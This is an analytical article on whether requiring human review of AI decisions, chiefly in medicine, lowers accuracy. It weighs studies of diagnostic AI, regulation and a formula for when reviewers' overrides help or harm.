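# When requiring human review makes AI decisions worse, and whether a very high testing threshold could replace it

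## Human review of AI decisions and the case against requiring it

In human review of AI decisions, a person checks what an AI system decides or recommends and can change it. Many governments require it for systems whose mistakes can hurt people. Some researchers think this requirement makes decisions worse once the system outperforms the reviewer. They would rather have regulators demand proof of exceptional performance first and let the system act alone after that.

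Suppose a patient tells an online urgent-care clinic that it burns when she urinates. An AI system asks her a series of questions and recommends an antibiotic suited to a simple bladder infection. A doctor then speaks to her and has to sign the prescription before the pharmacy fills it. His review improves her care if she mentions back pain and a fever and he realises that the infection has probably reached a kidney, which calls for different treatment. It harms her care if the infection is simple and he replaces the right drug with a worse one out of habit. If he signs without reading, she gets the drug the system recommended, but slightly later.

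Some evidence comes from a study of 461 real visits like this one. Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, who argue for autonomous medical AI, describe it in a reply that Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). The software chatted with each patient and recommended treatment, and a physician then saw the patient with those recommendations available. By their account, the physicians' own recommendations were worse than the software's. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, commenting on what appears to be the same study, points out that it covered mainly simple respiratory and urinary complaints, that the software offered no recommendation in 21% of cases, and that the physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded. The study also tested having a recommendation available, which is different from having to sign it. It is a reason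 to take the worry seriously, but it does not establish that requiring human review makes decisions worse.

### Terms

The *reviewer* is the person who checks the output. An *override* occurs when the reviewer rejects or replaces the output.

The online clinic has a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve, or can change, each decision before it takes effect. *Humans in the Loop*, a legal study by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), similarly defines the human in the loop as someone involved in one particular algorithmic decision. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) distinguishes the two by whether people take part in every decision or watch the system's overall operation.

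*Autonomous operation* means that a system's decisions take effect without a person reviewing each one. The term covers systems with a human on the loop as well as those that nobody watches in real time. If the clinic's software sent prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, it would operate autonomously even if a doctor were monitoring it on a dashboard. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* contrasts autonomous tools, including a prescription-renewal chatbot from the company Doctronic, with older software whose outputs a human checks, "at least in theory".

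Humans in the loop can have very different amounts of power over a decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of route-planning software, which can show the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the route with the driver step by step. A driver who can only accept or reject may turn down a good route but cannot replace it with a bad one. Similarly, letting the doctor rewrite a prescription allows him to correct a bad one but also to make a good one worse.

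For medicine there is a finer scale. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels:

- A0: the software supplies information.
- A1: it gives advice.
- A2: it prepares an action and carries it out once a human confirms.
- A3: it acts by itself within set bounds.
- A4: it manages care adaptively.

The dispute over mandatory review concerns the step from A2 to A3, where the system no longer needs a clinician to authorise the particular case. Liu and Liu grade a task and its action within a given workflow rather than a whole product, so one clinic's software could be at A3 for renewing a prescription and at A2 for starting a new drug. They also treat greater autonomy as optional and accept that some tasks may properly stay at A1 or A2.

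### Why the law puts a person in the loop

The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Laux, writing while the Act was still a proposal, found that lawmakers have several reasons for such rules. They expect human oversight to make systems safer and more accurate. They also want to protect legitimacy, accountability and dignity, which a correct answer alone does not secure. And they hope the public will trust the technology enough to use it.

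Crootof and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker worries about something that algorithms do badly and adds a person to make up for it, as if the result would have the strengths of both. They think combining the two creates new problems and requires its own rules. They take no side on whether a person or an algorithm should make a given decision, and they do not oppose human review in itself. Drawing on a survey by the scholar Ben Green, they count more than forty government policies that require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions.

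The law can also encourage human review without requiring it. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration updated in January 2026, software that lets a physician independently review the basis for a recommendation now falls outside the agency's regulation of medical devices. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an emergency physician who works for an AI company points out that this exemption covers only tools with a doctor in the loop. A company therefore has a reason to keep a doctor involved even if the doctor doesn't improve the decisions.

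### The argument against mandatory review

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that if a computer makes decisions because human judgement is not good enough for them, a human monitor has no sound basis for choosing which ones to accept. In 2019 Zerilli and colleagues concluded that high-stakes decisions should, with some exceptions, go only to tools that are significantly better than people. In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla wrote that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who corrects it is likely to worsen its performance, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The American Medical Association (AMA) insists that physicians must stay in the loop, Axios reported in *Doctors argue their role in the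 age of AI* (2026).

These writers do not all want the same thing, but their claims fit together into one argument:

1. The system outperforms people at the task.
2. Review then lowers accuracy.
3. Accuracy is what review is for.
4. A test can establish superior performance in advance, and monitoring can confirm that it lasts.

The conclusion is that regulators should replace mandatory review with a very high *testing threshold*, the measured performance a system must reach before it may operate autonomously.

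People who reject the conclusion reject different premises. Some doubt that the measured task is the one that matters. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that he does not think performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine. The physician Sumant Ranji makes a more testable version of this point in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, citing a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics. An AI decision aid improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change the rate of treatment failure. Because clinicians were using the AI, the trial does not show how AI would perform alone, but it does show that doing better on one part of the work does not necessarily improve patients' outcomes.

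Human review can raise accuracy even when the system outperforms the reviewer. Suppose the clinic's software is right 95 times in 100 and the doctor, working alone, 90 times. The doctor may still recognise some of the software's five mistakes, and if he accepts the rest of its recommendations, the pair will be right more often than either would be alone. Researchers call this *complementarity*. Whether it happens depends on how reviewers behave, so the claim that review lowers accuracy needs evidence beyond the system's better performance.

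Laux lists reasons for human review besides accuracy, which challenge the premise that accuracy is its purpose. If a patient is owed a person who will answer for the decision, a more accurate machine does not meet that obligation. Even a regulator who accepts the rest of the argument must still determine which systems qualify to operate without review, based on a test done before a system has handled most of its cases.

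The argument also depends on the testing threshold being very high. The Cicero Institute, a US policy group, has drafted a model state bill that would license companies to deliver care through AI, including AI that treats patients without human supervision of each case. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a commentary on the bill, a new provider starts on a two-year provisional licence and moves beyond it by performing at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". That standard is much lower than the argument requires. If a system only matches the doctor, there is little reason to expect the doctor's review to make its decisions worse. Legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed.

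### Useless review and harmful review

Critics of mandatory review do not always distinguish the claim that review achieves nothing from the stronger claim that it does harm. Suppose the clinic's software makes 100 recommendations, five of them wrong. If a doctor signs them all unread, five are still wrong, and the review has used time and money without correcting anything. If the doctor instead corrects two of the five but wrongly changes six good recommendations, nine are wrong, and the patients would have been better off without the review.

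Evidence that review is useless can count against the claim that it is harmful. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the argument of Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*. He expects *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, to keep impairing clinicians' judgement in high-pressure situations, and he thinks rushed health care leaves little time for careful oversight. If so, many reviewers will miss the software's errors. But a reviewer who nearly always accepts the software's decisions cannot lower its accuracy much, because he rarely changes them.

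According to Medical Economics, the *JAMA* paper blames nearly the opposite habit, algorithm aversion, which is a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even when people know it is more accurate. The paper reports that this aversion appears in roughly 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. It adds that physicians who rely on AI may lose proficiency at the tasks they hand over, which would make them worse reviewers later. One doctor can have both habits, approving errors when busy and overruling good advice in cases that interest him. Still, anyone who claims that review does harm has to show that doctors override AI advice and are wrong more often than not when they do, rather than just that they rubber-stamp it.

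The remedies also differ. If review is useless because someone set it up badly, one obvious remedy is to set it up better. The law firm DLA Piper describes organisations that keep a person "in the loop" on paper but give that person little time in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU privacy authority, favours improving review. EDPS (2025) called many common assumptions about human monitoring overly optimistic, and EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and lighter arrangements where it is low. If reviewers do harm even under good conditions, the case for removing them holds however little the review costs. Along similar lines, the European Parliament proposed in 2023 that overseers should not interfere with a system where that would worsen its performance.

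Even when human review doesn't affect accuracy, it can cause harms that a comparison of error rates would miss. Laux cites evidence that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, but that trust is misplaced if the human isn't really checking. Chiodo and colleagues worry that the reviewer may take the blame for a faulty system and so help keep it in use.

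### Control over the system as a whole

People can stop reviewing each decision and still control whether a system is used at all. Guidelines on the European Commission's website list "human-in-command" as a form of oversight alongside human in the loop and human on the loop. Chiodo and colleagues explain that this means people determine the high-level functioning of the system. Laux distinguishes overseers who can change a decision as it is being made from those who check afterwards, for example by reading system logs, and correct what went wrong.

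The urgent-care clinic could stop requiring a doctor's signature and still keep a good deal of control. It could limit the software to simple infections in otherwise healthy adults, have doctors audit a sample of prescriptions every month, and switch the software off if the results got worse. Liu and Liu propose controls like these, with the clinic withholding, downgrading or suspending a system's actions when the conditions supporting them are not met.

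The case for a testing threshold depends on such control, since monitoring protects nobody unless someone reads the results and has the authority to act on them. One provision of the Cicero Institute's bill therefore looks odd. Nonalgorithmic reports that the state would have 90 days to decide on an application, after which the company would automatically receive a provisional licence on its sworn attestation. A state that missed the deadline would give up its decision about whether to admit the system, which matters much more than giving up a doctor's signature on each prescription.

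## What it means for an AI system to outperform people

The case for dropping the doctor's signature at the urgent-care clinic starts from the claim that the software outperforms doctors, but that depends on which doctors it is compared with. The *comparator* is the human performance that a system is measured against. Suppose the clinic tests its software and several doctors on the same 1,000 patients, of whom 900 have a simple bladder infection and 100 have a kidney infection. These invented figures show how many patients would get the right treatment.

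| | Simple infection (900) | Kidney infection (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 873 | 60 | 933 |
| Average doctor | 828 | 80 | 908 |
| Doctor who would do the review | 810 | 75 | 885 |
| Average doctor with guidelines and a colleague to call | 855 | 88 | 943 |
| Best doctor | 864 | 95 | 959 |

The software beats the average doctor by 25 patients and loses to the best one by 26. Its maker could therefore truthfully advertise that it outperforms doctors, even though a good doctor can outperform it.

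Whether review lowers accuracy depends mostly on how the software compares with the doctor who would review its decisions, because his overrides are the ones that reach patients. He may be worse than average if the clinic gives the job to its newest staff. A patient choosing between the software and her usual care would want to know how it compares with the doctor she would otherwise see, working with whatever guidelines and colleagues he can consult. The best doctor is the natural standard for a very high testing threshold, but few patients ever see him, and a regulator who required software to match him might keep out software that is better than the care most people get now. In the reply that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler stress how far ordinary care falls short, citing estimates that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year and that 15% to 35% of older people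 living outside institutions receive drugs considered inappropriate for their age.

The choice of comparison group makes a large difference in real studies too. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. It questions a patient by chat, orders tests, reads the results, makes a diagnosis and arranges treatment. The "patient" is a second AI program that answers from the notes on a real emergency case. Two groups of physicians worked through the same 311 cases as MIRA under the same conditions. MIRA got the diagnosis right in 87.8% of cases. The first group, four board-certified physicians who had finished their specialist training, got 78.1% right. The second group, four doctors still in training and two board-certified physicians, got 71.1% right. MIRA's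 lead was therefore about 10 percentage points over the first group and 17 over the second.

Ferber and colleagues included the second group because it resembles the staff of a German emergency department. Germany has no separate specialty of emergency medicine, so the study doesn't show how MIRA would do against doctors who specialise in it. You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* makes a similar complaint about a study in *Science* by Peter Brodeur and colleagues, which didn't include emergency physicians. In that study, which Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes, OpenAI's o1-preview model received the triage notes for 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department. It reached the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, 67% of the time, against 55% and 50% for two senior physicians, a lead of about nine patients over the better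 of the two.

Researchers sometimes test doctors without their usual tools. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did on 56 difficult cases, but Medical Economics notes that the physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access. Few doctors would work that way on a baffling case. The software's unaided performance may still be impressive, but the result exaggerates its advantage over ordinary practice by an unknown amount.

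### Better on average

In the invented table, the software misses 40 of the 100 kidney infections and the average doctor misses 20. The software makes fewer mistakes overall only because simple infections are nine times as common. If the clinic considers missing a kidney infection more than 2.25 times as bad as prescribing the wrong drug for a simple infection, the average doctor does less harm than the software despite making more mistakes. A patient with back pain and a fever, which suggest a kidney infection, would have good reason to prefer the doctor however the clinic weighed the two mistakes.

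MIRA's results were similarly uneven. On a larger set of 574 cases, it identified 98.6% of appendicitis cases but only 77.6% of urinary tract infections and 72.4% of pneumonias, which the physicians also found harder. Its lead over the board-certified physicians was large for pancreatitis (95.2% against 78.6%) and small for blood clots in the lung, and it had no lead for pancreatic cancer. Someone deciding what MIRA could do unsupervised would therefore want to assess each condition separately.

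Differences in accuracy between groups of patients are harder to rule out. Ferber and colleagues reran 80 cases after changing details such as the patient's sex, language or level of anxiety. Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when they changed the patient's sex. They concluded that performance was stable because the drop was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. But the uncorrected 95% confidence interval for the drop was 2.5 to 17.5 points, and a test this small cannot rule out a difference that would matter a great deal to the patients affected.

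The direction of the errors matters too. In a separate experiment, Ferber and colleagues asked a modified MIRA which patients with pneumonia or a clot in the lung needed to stay in hospital. It never sent home a patient who should have stayed, but it recommended admitting 6 of the 20 clot patients who could safely have gone home. Its accuracy for clot patients was 85%, and would have been the same if all six mistakes had been patients wrongly sent home. Erring towards admission may be right for a dangerous condition, but a hospital short of beds might prefer a different balance.

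### How testers know the right answer

Any accuracy figure needs a source of correct answers. Some medical questions have fairly firm answers. Sensible Medicine gives the example of coeliac disease, which doctors confirm by finding certain changes in a biopsy of the small intestine. Teaching cases can also have firm answers. An article on a Harvard Medical School website describes seminars that Richard Cabot began at Massachusetts General Hospital in the early 1900s. An expert reasoned through a former patient's file, then compared his diagnosis with the pathologists' findings, often from an autopsy.

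Most decisions never get that kind of check. In MIRA's case, the diagnosis code the hospital recorded at discharge counted as the right answer. If the hospital was wrong and MIRA was right, MIRA was marked wrong. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that records can omit some of what was known when the patient arrived, so a single recorded label may misrepresent how well anyone did. A test like this can show that a system agrees with the hospital's doctors more often than other doctors do, but not that it is better than the doctors who supplied the answers. For treatment, MIRA requested 53.5% of the procedures on record and the board-certified physicians requested 38.3%. These figures measure how closely each followed what the hospital did, whether or not the hospital chose well.

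Sometimes a decision determines whether anyone finds out if it was right. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, and it affects decisions about bail, hiring and medical testing. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants who look identical on paper. She releases 60 of them, and 6 of those fail to return for trial. She detains the other 40 because something she noticed in the courtroom worried her. If 20 of those 40 would have failed to return, nobody will find out, because they were in jail.

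Software trained on the paper records of the released defendants will put everyone's risk at 10%, when the true figure is 26%, and recommend releasing all 100. Its predictions will still match the known outcomes exactly, and the judge will get no credit for the 20 people she was right to worry about. An employer has the same difficulty with the applicants it rejected, as does a doctor who sends a patient home without a test and never hears from her again.

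A partial remedy is available when a court assigns cases to judges at random and one judge releases nearly everybody. The outcomes of her cases then show much of what would have happened if the stricter judges had released more defendants. Without something like that, a developer who reports that a system beat human decision-makers on past cases has to assume that those people knew nothing useful beyond what they wrote down. MIRA's comparison with physicians has a related gap because its cases were chosen by final diagnosis. All 311 patients had one of eight conditions, so the comparison could not measure how often MIRA would diagnose a disease in someone who had none of the eight.

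### The JAMA essay

The best-known recent claim that AI outperforms doctors comes from the *JAMA* essay by Emanuel and his co-authors (2026), *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They reviewed articles on AI in medicine published since the start of 2024 and concluded that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks:

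- drawing medically relevant information out of the patient
- listing the diagnoses that could explain it
- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

The argument against review requires AI to outperform doctors, so showing that AI "rivals" them is not enough. The argument's main conclusion is also partly a forecast that superior autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", as quoted in Axios.

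For the first task, the essay relies on a study of Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a system designed to interview and diagnose patients. Actors played patients in 159 simulated consultations, and expert physicians rated how well AMIE and a group of primary care doctors had questioned them. The raters judged AMIE favourably 97% of the time on drawing out the patient's complaints, compared with 50% for the doctors. The figures were 85% and 50% on past medical history, and 68% and 45% on current medication. On family history they were 50% and 21%, which shows that a system can outperform doctors at a task and still do it rather badly. AMIE also prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for the doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of the essay for clinicians.

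In one cited study of diagnosis, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct answer first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. These were hard cases, so a doctor's score on them is little guide to how well they handle typical patients. The most practical result is from a 2023 randomised trial in people with type 2 diabetes. Those who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for those whose physicians adjusted it in the usual way. That is a real benefit on a narrow task, though some of it may come from adjusting the dose more often than appointments allow.

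According to Medical Economics, the paper acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated scenarios, that a few recent studies found physicians equal to or better than AI, for instance on atypical cases, and that language models still behave unpredictably in some adversarial tests. The paper makes an exception for radiology, where it argues that AI and doctors work best together because AI alone has not reliably outperformed radiologists.

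They also had to decide which studies to count. epocrates reports that they dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Much of their own evidence also comes from superseded models, but there is a reason to treat favourable results differently. If an old model beat doctors, a newer one probably would too, whereas an old model's failure does not show that its successors would fail. Still, discarding the unfavourable studies only leaves open whether newer models outperform doctors.

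Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Curai treats patients online with AI and keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, so a rule that let AI prescribe by itself could cut Curai's costs. The physician Vinay Prasad thinks critics overstate this conflict, since most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. He would welcome a rebuttal from someone without a conflict, as long as the journal did the same for every conflicted article. The financial interests are a reason for more caution about the parts of the essay that rest on the authors' judgement, such as which studies to leave out, but they don't make the AMIE ratings wrong.

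### Curated facts

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts the essay's main premise on one condition. "Given a curated set of facts," he wrote, AI will often outperform humans at diagnosis and management, and doctors may sometimes get in the way. He worries about who will select those facts, since patients usually don't know which details matter and someone has to ask them. The same objection applies to the Boston emergency study, in which the model worked from information the hospital's staff had already collected and did not interview or examine anyone.

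Wachter's evidence is a 2026 Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, in which AI diagnosed medical cases substantially worse when lay people consulted it than when it received a written clinical summary. A model that does well on a tidy case description may therefore do much worse for an untrained person using a chatbot at home.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler call it "just a bad study". They point out that the participants were describing someone else's illness. One was given a case that included the worst headache of the patient's life and told the AI about a "bad headache". They argue that a person who really had that headache would have called it the worst of their life, and would have repeated that when asked. They add that AMIE gathers information better than physicians do, and cite the study of real urgent-care visits as evidence that software can collect the facts from actual patients.

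Their criticism of the Oxford design is reasonable, but it also weakens their own best example, AMIE, whose patients were actors who also described an illness they did not have. MIRA's patients were even less realistic. They were programs answering from written discharge summaries, and Ferber and colleagues concede that their replies may be more orderly than what people say in an emergency department. The Oxford and AMIE results can both be true. Untrained people may get poor answers when they have to decide what to tell a chatbot, and a system built to conduct a medical interview may produce good ones by asking questions. An autonomous clinic would presumably use the second kind of system, so the Oxford study is a stronger warning about people consulting chatbots on their own than about the urgent-care clinic's software.

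The AMA's John Whyte objects more generally to the quality of the evidence, complaining, according to TecnoAndroid, that many of the studies are simulations, many were not blinded, and not all of them support the thesis. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast concerns the next four. That is a fair defence of a prediction, but it gives regulators nothing to act on now, because they have to decide about a particular system that already exists.

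Ranji's objection that better work need not mean healthier patients would apply even if the studies were flawless. He accepts that some process measures, such as whether a doctor followed the guideline, are closely linked to outcomes. But the AMIE ratings and MIRA's closer adherence to guidelines are both process measures, and he wants comparisons in real clinics that track patients' health, their experience, safety and unintended harm. According to the *JAMA* paper, current rules on liability, regulation and payment limit how far anyone can test AI alone in live care, which makes the trials Ranji wants difficult to run.

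The two sides have moved fairly close on diagnosis. Wachter expects that AI will eventually be able to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the patient's problem, which many doctors until recently assumed only humans would be able to do. Emanuel and his co-authors accept that surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures will keep doctors involved, since robots cannot yet perform them autonomously. The two sides still dispute how much a doctor contributes besides choosing the diagnosis and treatment. Wachter compares doctors to the doormen of expensive apartment buildings, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas keeping a physician in the loop will do more harm than good. The AMIE and MIRA studies cannot show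 that physician involvement does net harm, because the doctors and the AI worked separately.

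## How a reviewer changes a system's accuracy

When a doctor reviews the clinic software's recommendations, his *correction rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that he corrects, and his *false override rate* is the share of right ones that he changes to wrong ones. These two rates, along with how often the software is right before review, determine the accuracy of the reviewed decisions. Replacing one wrong drug with another doesn't change the accuracy, since the patient still gets a wrong drug.

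Let *a* be the software's accuracy, *c* the correction rate and *f* the false override rate. The software is right in a share *a* of cases, and the doctor leaves 1 − *f* of those alone. It is wrong in the remaining 1 − *a*, and he rescues a share *c* of them. So:

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review raises accuracy only if the doctor rescues more cases than he spoils, which means that (1 − *a*)*c* must be greater than *af*. Rearranging gives the condition:

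*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

As the software improves, a doctor reviewing its decisions has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change wrongly. Suppose the doctor corrects half of the software's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its right answers. If the software is 90% accurate, then among 1,000 patients the doctor corrects 50 of its 100 errors and wrongly changes 18 of its 900 right answers, so 932 patients get the right treatment instead of 900. If the software is 99% accurate, the doctor corrects 5 of its 10 errors and wrongly changes about 20 of its 990 right answers, so the number of patients who get the right treatment falls from 990 to about 975.

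| Software's accuracy | Ratio *c*/*f* that review must exceed | Accuracy after review by this doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 93.2% |
| 96.2% | 25 | 96.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 97.52% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 97.95% |

This doctor's ratio is 25, so his review neither raises nor lowers accuracy when the software is about 96.2% accurate. To improve on software that is 99.9% accurate, a doctor who catches half of its errors would have to wrongly change fewer than about one in 2,000 of its right answers. A doctor who caught every error would still have to wrongly change fewer than one in 999.

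This gives some support to the second premise of the argument against mandatory review, that review lowers accuracy once the system outperforms people. If a reviewer's correction rate and false override rate stay the same, and he makes any false overrides at all, he will lower the accuracy of any system that is accurate enough. But the rates may change. As the software improves, its remaining errors may be obscure ones that hardly any doctor would catch, which lowers the correction rate. The doctor may also learn to leave good recommendations alone, which lowers the false override rate. So nobody can work out how review would affect a 99% accurate system from how the same doctors handled a 90% accurate one.

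A clinic can find out whether review is helping by establishing the right answer for each case in which the doctor changed something, then comparing the number of rescues with the number of spoiled cases. It doesn't need to measure either rate or recheck the thousands of recommendations he signed unchanged, because only his changes can make the reviewed accuracy differ from the software's own. The count would leave out the errors he missed, so to learn his correction rate, the clinic would also have to check some of the recommendations he signed unchanged or slip deliberate mistakes into his queue.

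### When some mistakes are worse than others

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that each correction prevents *k* times as much harm as each false override causes. Review then does more good than harm if *c*/*f* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*) divided by *k*.

With the 99% software, the doctor needs a ratio of 99 and has only 25, so his review lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. It can still leave his patients better off. Suppose his five corrections are all kidney infections that the software missed, while his twenty false overrides give women with simple infections a less effective drug. If missing a kidney infection is ten times as bad as giving the less effective drug (*k* = 10), the ratio he needs drops to 9.9, and his review helps patients overall. The review is worthwhile as long as *k* is above about four.

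Weighting errors by the harm they do can also count against review. If software rightly refers a patient to hospital and a doctor overrides it and sends the patient home, that one override may do more harm than the doctor prevents by correcting several minor errors. Anyone who defends review on the ground that accuracy isn't everything therefore needs to know which mistakes reviewers prevent and which they add.

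### How a weaker reviewer can help

The formula does not include the doctor's accuracy when working alone, because what matters is whether he can tell the software's wrong outputs from its right ones. Suppose a doctor would choose the right treatment for only 70% of patients by himself, but reliably notices when the software has recommended penicillin to someone with a penicillin allergy. The 99% accurate software makes ten errors in 1,000 decisions. If two of them are of this kind, and he corrects those and approves everything else, accuracy rises to 99.2%. If he instead imposed his own answer every time he disagreed with the software, the reviewed decisions would be exactly as accurate as he is, so any doctor less accurate than the software would make them worse.

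A reviewer has the best chance of improving a system's accuracy when he knows something that the system doesn't. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a certain professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight. The professor's doctor knows that he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knew that would reject the prediction. Similarly, when the woman at the urgent-care clinic mentions her back pain only to the doctor, he has information that the system lacks.

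Meehl's example is convincing because a broken leg is easy to verify and nearly settles the question. Most of what a doctor notices about a patient is harder to verify and less decisive. If he overrides the software at every hint of tiredness or anxiety, he will often be wrong. The clinic could instead enter the new fact into the software and run it again, which would use what the doctor learned in conversation without relying on his judgement about what it implies.

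A reviewer is least useful when he makes the same mistakes as the system. Suppose software is right for 95 patients in 100 and a doctor working alone is right for 90. If the doctor would also get all five of the software's errors wrong, his own judgement cannot correct any of them, and his other five errors can only make the results worse. If he would get all five right, he can help, provided he can tell when to overrule the software. Software that learned from doctors' past decisions may well have learned their habitual mistakes too, in which case another doctor is a poor choice of reviewer.

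### The limits of combining two opinions

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining two parties' probabilities into one yes-or-no answer will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule amounts to nearly always following the same one. The theorem assumes that both parties are *calibrated*. If the question is whether a patient has a kidney infection, this means that of all the patients to whom a party gives a 90% chance, 90% have the infection.

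A natural rule is to follow whoever is more certain. This invented group of 15 patients shows how it can fail:

| Patients | Software's estimate | Doctor's estimate | Patients who have a kidney infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 1 |

Both were calibrated. Each gave a 90% estimate to ten patients, nine of whom had the infection, and a 20% estimate to five, one of whom did. Acting alone, either would have classified 13 of the 15 correctly. But whenever they disagreed, the more certain one was wrong, so a clinic that followed the more certain one would have classified only 12 correctly.

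The theorem describes what can happen, not what usually happens. A clinic with records of these patients could see that every disagreement was a false alarm and change its rule accordingly. But the new rule would fail for some other group of patients, so even if the software and the doctors are both capable and honest, the clinic would still need evidence about how their errors overlap.

Peng and colleagues do find one form of collaboration with a guarantee, in which one party corrects only the other's "obvious" errors. The doctor who steps in for penicillin allergies and signs off on everything else comes close to this. The result suggests that reviewers of a very accurate system should override it only on narrow grounds, although the theorem counts all errors equally and does not cover choices among several treatments.

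### Reviewing only some cases

A system's overall accuracy does not show large differences in accuracy between kinds of case, and the condition for useful review can hold for some kinds but not others. In the invented figures for 1,000 patients, the software chose the right treatment for 873 of the 900 with simple infections and 60 of the 100 with kidney infections. Suppose again that the doctor corrects half of the software's errors and changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones.

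For simple infections, the software is 97% accurate, so review improves accuracy only if the reviewer's ratio is above 32. The doctor's ratio is 25, and he corrects the software's error for about 13 patients but introduces an error for about 17. For kidney infections, the software is only 60% accurate, so the ratio only has to be above 1.5. In these cases, he corrects an error for 20 patients and introduces one for about one patient.

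| Arrangement | Patients who get the right treatment |
|---|---|
| No review | 933 |
| Doctor reviews everyone | 948 |
| Doctor reviews only the kidney infections | 952 |

Reviewing everyone is better than reviewing nobody, but reviewing only the kidney infections is better still and takes a tenth of the work. The clinic doesn't know in advance who has a kidney infection, but it could refer patients who report back pain or fever. If this picked out 80 of the 100 kidney infections and 45 of the 900 simple ones, and the software was as accurate on the referred patients as on others with the same infection, about 948 patients would get the right treatment. That is the same number as when the doctor reviews everyone, but the doctor would see 125 patients instead of 1,000.

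Referral could also make the reviewer better at catching errors. About a quarter of the recommendations referred to him would be wrong, compared with fewer than 7% of all recommendations, so he would have more reason to read them carefully.

All this depends on how cases are selected for review. A clinic could have the software refer patients when its confidence is low, but then the doctor would never see its high-confidence mistakes. The clinic could catch some of those by also using symptoms, drug allergies and other facts it can check independently to select cases. Selective referral is impossible if the law requires a person to approve every decision, or if the clinic lets the software treat everyone by itself.

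### Why reviewers let errors through

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge observed that the more advanced an automatic control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. The system does the routine work, and a person has to deal with its failures. Building on her paper and on later research, Zerilli and colleagues distinguish four difficulties, concerning the reviewer's capacity, attention, attitude and skill, all of which can lower the correction rate.

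A reviewer lacks *capacity* when he cannot judge whether the output is right. A person supervising high-speed financial trading cannot follow the trades as they happen, and by the time he diagnoses a fault the software may have made many more trades. Such a reviewer can accept every output and correct nothing, or overrule some by guesswork. Guesswork cannot help a system that is right more than half the time. He is as likely to overrule a right output, which always makes it wrong, as a wrong one, which may still be wrong after he changes it. His correction rate will therefore be no higher than his false override rate.

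Even a knowledgeable reviewer runs out of *attention*. Bainbridge cited studies in which highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. A doctor who sees 40 patients a day with software that is 99% accurate would see one error every two and a half days on average.

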